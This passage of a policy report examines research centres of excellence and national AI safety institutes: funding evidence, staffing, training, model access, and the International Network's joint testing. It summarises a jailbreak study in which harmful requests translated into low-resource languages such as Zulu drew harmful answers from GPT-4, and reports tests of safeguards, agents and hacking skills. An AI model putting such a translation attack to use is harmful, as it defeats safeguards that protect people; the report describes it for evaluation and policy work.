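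The largest centres started well and then declined, while those in the smaller half tended to improve. By the last three years of the grants there was no significant difference between the two groups. This may be because large centres spend more of their time on coordination. The average also hides differences between fields, since a laboratory with expensive equipment needs a bigger grant than a group of theorists.

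Other research partly supports smaller grants. Bloch and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a research group needs about five to eight members to work well, with no clear benefit from growing much beyond that. In Canada, Fortin and Currie found that researchers with larger grants had less scientific impact per dollar, and concluded that funders should spread their money more widely. However, they studied grants to individuals, which cannot pay for the shared equipment or mix of specialists that a centre can.

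### Recruitment and the groups left outside

Danish centres mostly grew by hiring young researchers. In the 20 or so centres for which Bloch and colleagues had staff data, the average number of scientists rose from 25 in the first year to 43 in the fifth. The average number of doctoral students rose from about ten to 17 and of postdoctoral researchers from about eight to 13, while the number of senior academics barely changed. Their share of highly cited papers held steady as these less experienced researchers joined, which suggests that the centres trained them well.

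The foundation's own grants stayed roughly constant, so other funders paid for the growth. On average, a centre raised extra money each year equal to 18% of its five-year grant. A centre with €5 million from the foundation would therefore have raised about €4.5 million more over five years. About €3.6 million of that would have come from other Danish sources, public and private. Without the centre, some of this Danish money would presumably have gone to other Danish researchers. The other €0.9 million or so would have come from abroad, which makes it the clearest gain for the country as a whole.

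The centres' leaders may not have become much better at winning grants. In most of the Nordic cases, Langfeldt and colleagues found no measurable increase in the leaders' own grants from the EU or their main national funder. Some national programmes in Denmark and Finland were closed to centres, which limited how much funding one group could accumulate. In interviews, however, staff and partners reported more recruitment from abroad, more work across disciplines and more willingness to take risks.

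In 2018 Italy's government chose 180 university departments, about the top quarter, for five years of extra funding. *Excellence funds, excellent outcomes?* (Cattadori, Frattola and Lazzaro, 2025) followed funded and unfunded applicants over time. Frattola reported in an EUI summary of the study, published under the same title, that by 2023 the funded departments had hired six more academics on average than the others, an increase of about 8%. They published 12% more, but output per person did not rise significantly except in large science departments.

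The "excellent" label itself attracted students. First-year enrolment in the departments that received it rose by 13% within three years, especially among high-achieving students. This helped the departments, but many of the additional students would probably have gone to another Italian university otherwise.

Difference-in-differences also cannot correct for recruitment between departments. If a funded department hires a professor from an unfunded one, the gap between them widens by two people although the country has gained nobody. The Italian estimate of six extra academics may therefore overstate the national gain. Rizzo and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Beyond the badge of honour*, found that funded departments created new posts at several career stages and filled many of them from outside. The benefit was greater in second-tier departments than in the top ones, particularly for junior posts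 that can lead to permanent jobs. A new junior post is more likely than a senior transfer to add someone to the country's research workforce. Recruiting from abroad also adds to that workforce, and the OECD lists it among the things excellence schemes pay for.

Carayol and Maublanc found that French and German universities that won funding barely kept their position against similar European universities, while those that did not win lost ground. They do not show that the programmes caused this decline, but they suggest that the two governments may have neglected wider reforms that would have helped ordinary universities. They also cite studies of China and Taiwan in which publications grew faster at the universities that had not been selected.

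Concentrating funding can also change which subjects a university covers. In Germany, Schubert and colleagues found that funding was associated with a larger share of students in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, and a smaller share in the social sciences and economics. The social sciences and humanities had won many of the graduate schools but few of the clusters.

### How a centre builds capacity

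Papers and citations measure only part of what governments want from a centre. Hellström (2018), in *Centres of Excellence and Capacity Building*, compared twelve schemes in six countries to see how their aims turned into lasting abilities. Most of the schemes set out to build networks, develop skills and pass on expertise, but Hellström concluded that the most important result was "meta-capacity", the ability to plan and carry out research and research policy in new ways. Academic work became more professional, and universities learned to set their own priorities and manage research towards them.

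A university that has run a centre for ten years has had to choose a subject, recruit for it over several rounds, persuade departments to share equipment and defend its choices to outside reviewers. It can use that experience for its next centre, even in another field. A university that has received only individual project grants may never have had to do these things.

Hellström (2018) describes how the money has this effect. Stable funding gives researchers slack, meaning time and money not already committed to a particular task. It also lets a centre gather enough people for each specialist to find useful partners, and it encourages the specialists to work together. As a result, the centre can change direction when a better question comes up. A series of short grants worth the same total would probably not have this effect, because each grant ties researchers to a plan they wrote before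 they started.

This explanation is plausible and fits what staff told Langfeldt and colleagues about risk-taking. But it comes from comparing a few schemes, which cannot show how large the effect is. "Meta-capacity" is also hard to measure, and a funder could use the idea to defend almost any programme with disappointing results.

The design of a scheme affects how much of this learning takes place. Bergström and Österberg argue that funders should hold repeated competitions within the same programme, because this gives universities a reason to build permanent arrangements for supporting centres and supplying data on them every year. A government that announces a single centre and no later rounds gives other universities little reason to prepare. Bergström and Österberg also consider the mid-term evaluation the most important of those a centre goes through.

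### Payment by results in the African Centres of Excellence

Most of the European schemes pay a centre first and evaluate it later. The World Bank's African Centres of Excellence, a university programme that marked its tenth anniversary in 2025, pays out much of its money only after a centre has achieved agreed results.

The sums are large for the universities concerned. The project that the World Bank approved in 2019 for six countries, including Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal, had a total cost of $407 million, of which the Bank provided $225 million, according to Early Warning System's *First Africa Higher Education Centers of Excellence for Development Impact*. A second project followed that year, and its proposed grants included $12 million for the Gambia and $10 million for Niger (World Bank, *Second Africa Higher Education Centers of Excellence for Development Impact Project*, 2019).

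Each project releases money for results on a list of "disbursement-linked indicators", which include student numbers, internships, research publications and stages of construction work. A centre reports its results, and verifiers check them against the rules before any payment. The Association of African Universities' *Regional Operations Manual* (2020) provides for these verifiers to be independent of the centres.

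The checks do filter out some claims. The Association of African Universities reports that in early 2024 reviewers considered 834 publications eligible, but the project approved only 479. In the same period, 20 centres submitted 29 construction milestones, of which the project approved 26 and deferred three. A funder that pays in advance would probably not have looked at each building and article so closely.

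The programme seems to have reached many students. *Western Africa*, a report on its first phase, found that the centres in Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal accounted for more than 20% of postgraduate enrolment in the key fields in those countries in 2017/18. It credited the project with the same share of newly qualified students, which is too generous because some of them would have enrolled in other departments without the centres.

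Payment by results also encourages a centre to neglect whatever the list leaves out. If a new student brings in money but good supervision does not, a centre has a reason to admit more students than its staff can teach properly. If every approved paper counts the same, two quick papers earn twice as much as one difficult one. A centre is paid for building a laboratory but may not be paid for maintaining it over the next ten years. Quality rules, such as extra credit for better journals, can help, but each rule creates another target and more work for the checkers.

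Payment deadlines can also distort decisions. The Association of African Universities' *A Results-Based Approach to Higher Education Transformation* set a deadline of early February 2025 for the last payments linked to students, internships and publications. The final round of payments in April covered only the other results, and the project was due to end in June. After the February deadline, a centre apparently had no financial reason to recruit another student.

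The incentives also end when the payments do. As the project neared its end, university leaders met in April 2025 to discuss how to keep the centres going without donors, according to the Association of African Universities' *Championing Sustainability and Institutional Transformation in African Universities*. The association had already told centres that they needed other sources of income. A centre organised around the results one funder pays for may find that other funders want different things.

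### What carries over to AI safety

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that well-funded centres reliably train people. A government that wants more AI safety researchers in ten years has good reason to provide stable funding for doctoral students and junior posts. It should be more cautious about assuming that a centre's output would not have existed without it. Much of the apparent success of older programmes came from choosing groups that were already good, and an AI safety centre that recruits well-known researchers will look productive for the same reason.

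The new centres will be harder to evaluate. AISI has no close comparator, because no other British body does the same work with the same access. Its grant schemes would be easier to evaluate, because applicants who narrowly won funding could be compared with those who narrowly missed it. With only a few dozen awards per round, though, the results would be imprecise.

The older studies also measured success in ways that don't suit AI safety well. Bloch and colleagues left out twelve Danish centres in the humanities, social sciences and computer science because the citation database covered those fields poorly. AI safety and governance research falls largely within those fields. Some of its most useful results, such as finding a flaw that a company then quietly fixes, never appear in a journal. Paying a centre for each published evaluation would be worse, because the centre could earn the most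 by running easy tests on public models.

The estimates of the best size don't apply to the largest institutes either, because they are based on small university centres. AISI's planned core budget for 2025/26 was around fifty times the €1.5 million at which the Danish centres peaked. The estimates are more relevant to university centres that study AI governance or work with public models, since these need people more than equipment.

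AI research also moves much faster than most of the sciences in these studies. Ghirelli and colleagues followed researchers for up to nine years, whereas AISI's hardest cyber range is already too easy for the newest models. A five-year research plan would soon be out of date, so the flexibility that Hellström describes is probably more valuable in AI safety than elsewhere, provided that a centre can change its subjects without reapplying for funding.

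Earlier centres could usually buy or build what they needed to study, but the effect of a grant for frontier AI safety research may depend on an access agreement that the funder does not control.

The most encouraging part of the older evidence is that Danish centres could grow quickly, because doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are relatively cheap. High salaries make that growth harder to repeat in AI safety. At the £145,000 or so that AISI offered for senior technical posts in 2025, €1.5 million a year would pay about nine people, before any spending on computing. AI companies can also hire a centre's junior researchers as soon as they are trained. A government can pay more, train more people than it needs or accept that many will leave, but each of these makes an additional researcher in a public centre more expensive than an estimate based on the Danish figures.

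## What AI safety centres have done for national research capacity

National research capacity is the people, skills, equipment, model access and lasting institutions that allow a country to do research and use it. A centre can add to one part of it while taking from another. When AISI hires a professor, the government gains an adviser, but a university loses someone who taught and supervised students. The clearest gain so far is that a few governments, above all Britain's, now have experts on their own staff. There is much less evidence that the centres have increased the total number of AI safety researchers in their countries, partly because few people have tried to count them and new researchers take years to train.

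### Staff, pay and turnover

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest known staff of the national AI safety institutes. It had about 200 people in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, put the number at roughly 100 in May, perhaps because it counted only technical staff.

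| Body | Staff | Date and scope |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 200 | June 2026; more than 100 are technical |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | 2025; includes lawyers and policy staff who work on the AI Act |
| Japan's institute | About 30 | End of 2025; the government wants to reach about 200 |
| South Korea's institute | About 30 | Planned size when it opened in November 2024 |
| US center | No official figure | Six teams, none of them hiring in September 2026 |

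Most of AISI's offers for technical posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute also makes a pension contribution of about 29% of the basic salary, excluding the technical allowance. The director's salary ranges from £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director could earn much less than the best-paid researchers. In the US, federal rules cap most civil servants' pay at a little under $200,000 a year, and the House bill's special pay rates would cover only 15 experts.

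Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The Star, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that low pay may be a bigger obstacle to keeping people than to attracting them. A young researcher may accept a modest salary for two years for rare experience, but is less likely to accept it for ten.

AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate. It expects its next director to stay for at least three years, though the contract does not require this. A 200-person institute would have to recruit about 67 people a year to remain the same size if staff stayed for an average of three years, or 40 if they stayed for five.

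The US center has been more disrupted. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent recruits, expected to lose their jobs, and that the cuts would gut the center. The center was only about a year old, so recent recruits probably made up much of its staff. But the story appeared before the dismissals and gave no count of people who left.

By early 2026 NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions in just over a year, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. The center is separate from that laboratory, so its own losses may have been different. The center lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026.

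### What a country gains from a hire

Suppose a new centre hires 40 researchers from the country's universities, 30 from its companies and 30 from abroad. The country has gained only 30 researchers, because the other 70 already worked there.

The national gain rises above 30 if the universities and companies fill the empty posts with people who would otherwise not have entered the field, or if the 70 do more useful work at the centre than they did before. If the old employers fill half of the posts with newly trained people, the country gains another 35. If access to unreleased models makes the work of the 70 20% more valuable, that is equivalent to another 14 researchers, which brings the total to 30 + 35 + 14 = 79. But if a university freezes its empty posts to save money, the gain stays much closer to 30, and the country has fewer people to teach the next generation.

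The result also depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. If ten of the 70 were about to take jobs in San Francisco, keeping them in the country is worth as much as attracting ten researchers from abroad. Recruits who switch from other AI work enlarge the safety field without enlarging the AI workforce. If 20 of the 30 company recruits had been working on advertising or search, the country gains 50 safety researchers at once (these 20 and the 30 from abroad) but only 30 AI researchers overall.

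Nobody outside AISI can do this calculation with real figures, because the institute has not published its recruits' previous employers. The Star reports that they came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Some of them were probably new to AI safety, which counts in the institute's favour. AISI has also recruited from abroad. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is an American who studied computer science at Harvard and chose London over a technology job in San Francisco.

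The US center employs only American citizens, most of whom presumably live in the country already, so it must immediately add almost no researchers to the US. It can increase national research capacity only through work its staff could not do outside government and through the people who take their old jobs.

The loss to universities can be serious even when few people leave. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that after AI professors left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, fewer of those universities' students went on to found AI companies. A move to a government institute may do less harm, since the institute publishes more of its work than most companies do, but the students still lose a teacher. Part-time posts are one way to avoid this. Yarin Gal, the first research director of the taskforce that became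 AISI, kept his position at Oxford.

People who leave a centre can strengthen other institutions. By June 2026, Oliver Ilott, an early director of AISI, had become the science ministry's senior official for emerging technology and AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went to Anthropic. Her knowledge stayed in the US, but a British researcher who moved to California to join the company would take theirs out of the UK. These two cases both involve directors and may not show where most staff go. AISI could settle that at fairly low cost by reporting each year, without names, where its recruits came from and where its leavers went.

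### Training new researchers

Doctoral training adds people to the field more directly than hiring does, but slowly. In October 2023 UKRI chose York to host a doctoral centre in safe AI. It is one of 12 AI training centres that share £117 million (University of York, 2023), an average of £9.75 million each. That average would pay for about 49 doctorates at £200,000 per student, the amount UKRI later allowed its new AI laboratories. The York centre planned to admit its first students in 2024/25. Since a British doctorate takes around four years, few of them will graduate before 2028.

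York's students study the safety of autonomous systems, such as robots, throughout the systems' working lives. They learn to build and check the case that a system will remain safe as conditions change, drawing on engineering, law, philosophy and the social sciences. A graduate could help a regulator judge a surgical robot, but would probably need further training to test whether a frontier model can break into a computer network. Britain needs both skills, and a count of "AI safety doctorates" would not show how many people have each.

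The York centre built on existing work at the university. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* explains that the foundation, a charity, set up a programme on autonomous systems with the university in 2018, and that this programme identified the shortage of graduates. Because York already had this programme, some of the students might have come anyway. The foundation expects students to spend time on secondment at regulators or policy bodies, which could spread expertise to organisations that would struggle to recruit an AI researcher of their own.

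Canada has put more of its money into research projects than into doctorates. By February 2026, Brooks reported, CIFAR was supporting 16 projects through the Canadian institute's research programme. The four newest are part of the Alignment Project, and each grant would pay for perhaps two or three junior researchers for a year. Three of the four leaders already held AI chairs from CIFAR, so their grants probably changed what established researchers study more than they added new researchers. The fourth grant brings in methods from another science that the field did not have. Its leader, Yonatan Kahn, proposed using simulated data from high-energy physics to test how AI models learn. Researchers seldom know exactly how a model's training data was produced, but they do know this for simulated data, so they can check whether the model has learned the right structure.

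Singapore founded its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with a target of training about 100 researchers. India's much larger AI programme aims to support 500 doctoral fellows and several thousand other students, but they can work on any part of AI. Neither figure shows how many people will end up in safety research.

Philanthropists also pay for training. They fund short fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London, and some of the people the institutes hire learned the subject that way. When AISI recruits one of them, the fellowship is at least partly responsible for the extra researcher. The best test of any of these schemes would be how many of its graduates still work in the field five years later, and the York centre won't be able to report that until the 2030s.

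### Computing and access to models

The centres have given a small number of people very good access to computers and models. Their effect on everyone else is mixed.

AISI has priority on public computers including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that researchers across the country share. This priority shifts computing time from other users to AISI without adding to the national total. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 AI chips. If AISI reserved a tenth of them for a month, it would use roughly 390,000 chip-hours, enough for 39 university projects of 10,000 chip-hours each. AISI's work may well justify that use, but the national total grows only when the government buys more machines, as it has promised to do.

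Some academics have received computing power through the centres, but only for as long as their Alignment Project grants last. AISI's free software helps a much larger group, although universities still have to pay for the computing power to run tests with it.

Access to unreleased models has spread much less. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the US that could test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Star, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Only AISI's staff had this access, so professors at British universities had to rely on the published findings.

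Even the AI Security Institute (AISI) sees only part of what the companies know. It describes its access to their development methods as "privileged", but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the companies train their leading models. Both could be true if a company explains its safeguards and safety procedures but keeps its training data and methods secret. Without that information, an institute can measure what a model does but will find it harder to work out why.

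The usual measure of access is the number of models a centre has tested. AISI's total of more than 30 counts tests before and after release alike, and treats a two-day check the same as a two-month study. It also leaves out academics' access to models. To widen access without increasing the risk of leaks, a government could bring university researchers into the centre for a few months at a time. AISI already takes some people on secondment and the US center has arrangements for guest researchers, so both could do this without new legislation.

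### Papers by country

The most widely used count of AI safety papers by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University and covers 2017 to 2022. In that count, safety made up about 2% of AI research, and American institutions led the field. All of the government institutes opened later, so the count is a useful baseline but cannot measure their effect. To be comparable, a count for 2025 or 2026 would have to use the same definition of safety research, which is difficult because the field's vocabulary changes every year.

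Even a perfect count of papers by country would not measure a centre's contribution. Suppose a paper has four authors: two at Google DeepMind's London office, one at Britain's AISI and one in Toronto. If each country gets full credit, Britain and Canada both score one. If the authors share the credit equally, Britain gets 0.75 and Canada 0.25, but only a third of Britain's share comes from AISI, the public institute. A country with a large company laboratory can therefore rise in the rankings while its centres and universities publish less.

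A national count will also understate AISI's influence. The Alignment Project funds teams in several countries, which is good for the science, but it means some of the work AISI has paid for will appear in other countries' totals.

A count also misses whatever a government keeps private. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that someone had told the US center to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If the center stopped publishing but kept testing, its staff would keep their skills and officials could still use the results, but American universities and companies could not check the new findings or build on them.

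### Whether governments can use the findings

AISI has probably made the most difference to the government's ability to understand researchers' results and act on them. Without that ability, a country may have excellent researchers and still make poor decisions about AI.

AISI designed its leadership partly for this purpose. Its director and its chief research officer run the institute as equals. The research officer leads the science, while the director handles policy, national security and operations, and must give ministers advice they can use quickly. Jade Leung already gave the institute a direct link to the Prime Minister. In September 2026 she also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

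The Prime Minister's evidence to Parliament on 30 November is an example of this arrangement, because he had technical advice from one public body and evidence of actual attacks from another. In the transcript that Byrne published, Andy Burnham quotes the institute's letter and says that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also calls the institute "a global asset".

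Burnham's proposals will require more of the expertise that Britain has been trying to build. He suggested that independent experts who check on developers could work inside the companies' laboratories. If AISI placed five people in each of four companies, it would need 20 specialists, nearly a fifth of the 100 or so technical staff it reported in June. That would leave fewer people for its own research unless it recruited replacements.

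There is no good measure of a government's ability to use research. Counting briefings or letters to ministers would reward a centre for writing more of them. A better test would follow a sample of important findings and record who received each one, how long they took to respond and what they changed. AISI has not published anything like this. Its channels to ministers depend heavily on a few people, such as Leung, who could leave or lose influence after an election.

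Much of the US government's ability to understand AI may lie outside its AI safety center. According to the Office of Senator Budd, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security gave instructions to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Their agencies have far more staff and authority than the center. A weaker center does not necessarily mean that the government understands AI less well, but it makes it harder for the public to judge how well the government understands it.

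### A comparison of 24 countries

The widest comparison of countries comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. In November 2026 it published the study led by Qiao and colleagues, which checks public records for 130 separate facts about each of 24 countries. Six of them concern capacity for safety research:

- The country has a national institute, laboratory or programme for AI safety research.
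- The government has set aside money for such research.
- The government or a national institution has published a method for assessing or classifying AI risks.
- The government or a national institution has released a report on AI safety or risk since the start of 2024.
- Institutions in the country have published safety research since then.
- They take part in international safety research or joint tests.

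Qiao and colleagues combine the six answers into one grade from S, the highest, to D. An S requires all of the first four. An A requires a national body, a report, and either funding or a method. They call a country's arrangements "relatively stable" if it earns either grade, and nearly half of the 24 countries did. They do not give separate totals for the six answers. For comparison, about two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, fewer than 40% for testing models as an attacker would, and about a fifth for controlling how developers release and run their systems.

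The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall and had stronger foundations in safety research and evaluation. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China, Brazil and South Africa, had made progress in setting up institutions and monitoring risks, but were weaker in holding developers to account and in international cooperation. The study combines lower-middle-income and low-income countries into one group, which reached a similar overall level but had larger gaps in technical safety and evaluation. This group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so it is weak evidence about poorer countries in general. The study reports these differences for broad areas of policy, not for the six research questions.

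The grading favours official institutions over research. A country whose universities publish hundreds of good safety papers gets only a C if it has no national programme, official method or government report, while a country with one small laboratory, one framework and one report could get an A. Singapore met the requirement for a national programme in 2024 by giving an existing centre a new title, whether or not its research changed. One report since 2024 is enough, so the US centre's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models would still count even if the centre stopped publishing.

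Qiao and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They do not rank the countries, they publish their criteria, and they warn that failing to find a record does not prove that an arrangement is missing. But China is among the countries the study grades, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped to write it. Zeng Yi, one of the study's co-leaders, works at the institute. The study also has a co-leader from the University of Cambridge and contributors from many countries, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The study is a good guide to which governments have set something up, but it cannot show how well any of these bodies works or whether the country would have had the same researchers without them.

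### Countries without a frontier developer

A centre in India or South Africa has no frontier developer nearby to hire from or ask for unreleased models. It can still do a good deal of useful research, because many important questions are about how existing models behave in places their developers know little about.

Language is the best example. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach, at Brown University in the US, used ordinary translation software to put harmful requests into languages with little online text, sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and translated the answers back into English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reports that the model gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in Zulu, compared with fewer than 1% in English. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded 79% of the time. The researchers needed no special access and did not have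 to speak Zulu. Native speakers in Cape Town could test much more, including slang, mixed languages and requests that are dangerous only in a local context.

The African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town plans to build tools for African languages, Engineering News reported. It also plans to develop rules for governing AI that suit African conditions, involve local communities and help Africans take part in international decisions. A sensible early measure of success would be whether an African regulator, bank or health service uses one of the hub's tools, since a paper about the tool would show only that the hub had built it.

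Open-weight models also help such centres, because a team in Cape Town or Jodhpur can download one, examine its internal workings and test it without anyone's permission. The best of these models trailed closed ones by only a few months in AISI's cyber tests. The team will usually be too late to warn the world about a new ability, but it can find out what that ability means for its own country.

India lacks a frontier AI developer, but subsidies make computing less of an obstacle for its researchers. The government's AI mission has made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and companies at a subsidised price of around ₹65 per chip per hour. A university team using eight chips for 1,000 hours would pay ₹520,000, a little over £4,000. That much computing is enough for many tests of open models, but far too little to train one that could compete with the best. A researcher in South Africa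 without a similar subsidy has to rely on grants or credits from a company.

Centres in India and South Africa will find it much harder to test models before release. India may be able to negotiate early access because no large AI company wants to lose so many users. South Africa has less bargaining power and would probably do better to ask jointly with other African countries. Without such an agreement, both have to rely on tests from London or Washington, which are unlikely to cover Zulu or the needs of an Indian hospital.

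Keeping trained people may be harder still. Many Indian AI researchers already work abroad, and graduates of the Cape Town hub will appeal to employers in Europe and the US. If ten of the 30 foreign recruits in the hiring example had just finished their training in Cape Town, South Africa would lose them to the richer country, and their move would not increase the number of safety researchers worldwide. British and Canadian aid is paying for the hub, so the two governments could undermine their own project by recruiting its best graduates. They could reduce the damage by offering joint posts, or fellowships that include a funded job in South Africa afterwards.

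## Duplication between centres and how work is divided

Several centres test the same few models for the same few dangers. The UK's AISI, the US center and the EU AI Office have all studied how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Repeating a test in two countries mainly uses up specialists' time. Inside Britain, AISI and the Centre for AI Measurement both work on ways to test advanced AI, and two bodies in one country may also compete for staff. Centres also write guidance on subjects that international standards organisations are starting to cover, which leaves companies to work out which guidance to follow.

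### When another test is worth its cost

Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that each new institute was likely to add less than the one before, because most of the institutes' evaluations had little to do with their own countries. They suggested that countries specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the supply of computer chips, could work on governing AI through access to computing power. The UK and Canada could concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on regulation. Smaller countries could share a regional institute.

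They also saw problems with dividing the work. Information may not flow easily between an institute that only does research and one that belongs to a regulator, or between countries that restrict trade with each other. They defended some redundancy because a second institution can still provide protection if the first one fails.

Independent tests by several institutes are more likely to find a model's dangerous ability than one institute's test alone. Suppose each test has a 60% chance of finding it. Two independent tests will both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so at least one will find it 84% of the time. A third independent test raises the figure to 93.6%.

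In practice, institutes often use the same public tasks and software, so they are likely to miss the same things. Suppose their shared method cannot detect 30% of dangerous abilities, perhaps because these appear only when the model has a tool that none of the tests provide. If each test finds six-sevenths of the other 70%, one test still has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, but no number of tests can raise that chance above 70%.

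| Institutes testing | Chance that at least one finds the ability, independent tests | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% |
| Two | 84% | 68.6% |
| Three | 93.6% | 69.8% |

A third institute testing for the same danger raises the chance of finding it by 9.6 percentage points if its test is independent of the first two, and by about one point if it shares their blind spot. If it tested instead for an equally detectable danger that nobody else was testing for, it would have a 60% chance of finding that danger. Repeating the first test is therefore better only if the first danger matters more than six times as much as the neglected one (60 ÷ 9.6 = 6.25), or about 49 times as much if the institutes share the blind spot.

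More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, three independent tests will together flag about 14%, unless the institutes compare results before announcing anything.

The calculation leaves out the risk that an institute will stop working or lose access to models. In 2026 the US center reportedly stopped publishing its research, and AISI went 17 days without access to new models. A country that relied on one of them for all its information about frontier models would have had no substitute. This risk is a good reason to have at least two institutes that can do the same work, but a much weaker reason to have ten.

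The British and American institutes divided the work when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST described their tests as "separate but complementary". The institutes had the model for a limited period, so this presumably let them run a wider range of tests than if both had run every test.

### How the International Network works

The main forum for dividing work between countries is the International Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul, but the US government confirmed Kenya as the final initial member instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. The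 membership was the same in July 2026, so India and China, which have bodies of their own, were still not members.

At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The commitments are loose. Members "plan" to do things, often only "as appropriate", and none has to drop a line of work because another member already does it.

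Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it as a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation itself. They proposed full voting rights for countries with established institutes, more limited roles for other countries and for companies, and a small secretariat. They warned that it could be wasteful for every country to set up an institute just to join.

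In December 2025 the members took a smaller step, making the UK the Network's coordinator and giving the group its present name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of its priorities. The ten members can probably agree on measurement more easily than on which risks matter most, especially since the American government turned against the language of safety. The US still takes part, but in February 2026 NIST (2026) said that its center would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

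Sharing results would do the most to reduce duplication, because an institute that can read another's findings may not need to repeat the test. But Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out that companies may be less willing to provide a model voluntarily if they expect institutes to share the results widely. Governments may also want to keep findings about cyberattacks or weapons from some other members. If the ten members arranged all their sharing in pairs, they would need 45 agreements.

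### The joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. Their main purpose was to compare methods, not to find dangerous models.

| Exercise | Led by | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open model on mathematics, reading and 14 languages | The three leaders |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore | Two open models' safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
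| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (cyber) | Agents' safety in nine languages, and their hacking skills | Singapore, France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia |

The pilot provides the best evidence that repetition can catch errors. All three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same primary-school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's first result was 89.9%, which it might well have published if it had worked alone. The highest and lowest scores were more than five points apart. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British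 94.8%.

The same exercise included a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The US scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore at 77.5% and the UK at 73.3%, though none had made a mistake. The American team had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. An official who saw only one of these scores could easily have taken it for a fixed property of the model.

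The language exercise needed skills that only some members had. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on all of them and used a third model to judge the answers. Native speakers at the various institutes then checked those judgements. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

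Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese with slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results. The main figures came from a single run in each language, and often few people checked the answers, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

For the exercise on agents, the members prepared about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, such as programs for sending email or moving money. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the highest rates of safe behaviour in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier test of conversations. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

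The AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This is a good reason to involve many countries, because a second laboratory in London running the same automated judge would probably repeat its errors, while a Kenyan reader can spot a failure in Kiswahili that the judge missed.

In the cyber part of the exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia repeated some tests and divided others between them. They first ran two models on the same public hacking tasks with identical settings, to check that their systems gave consistent results. Each then varied different settings, such as the agent's instructions or how much text it could produce. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found that software faults in the test environment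 had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. If all three had tested every setting, they would have used about three times as much computing for little extra information.

### Who runs the tests and who translates them

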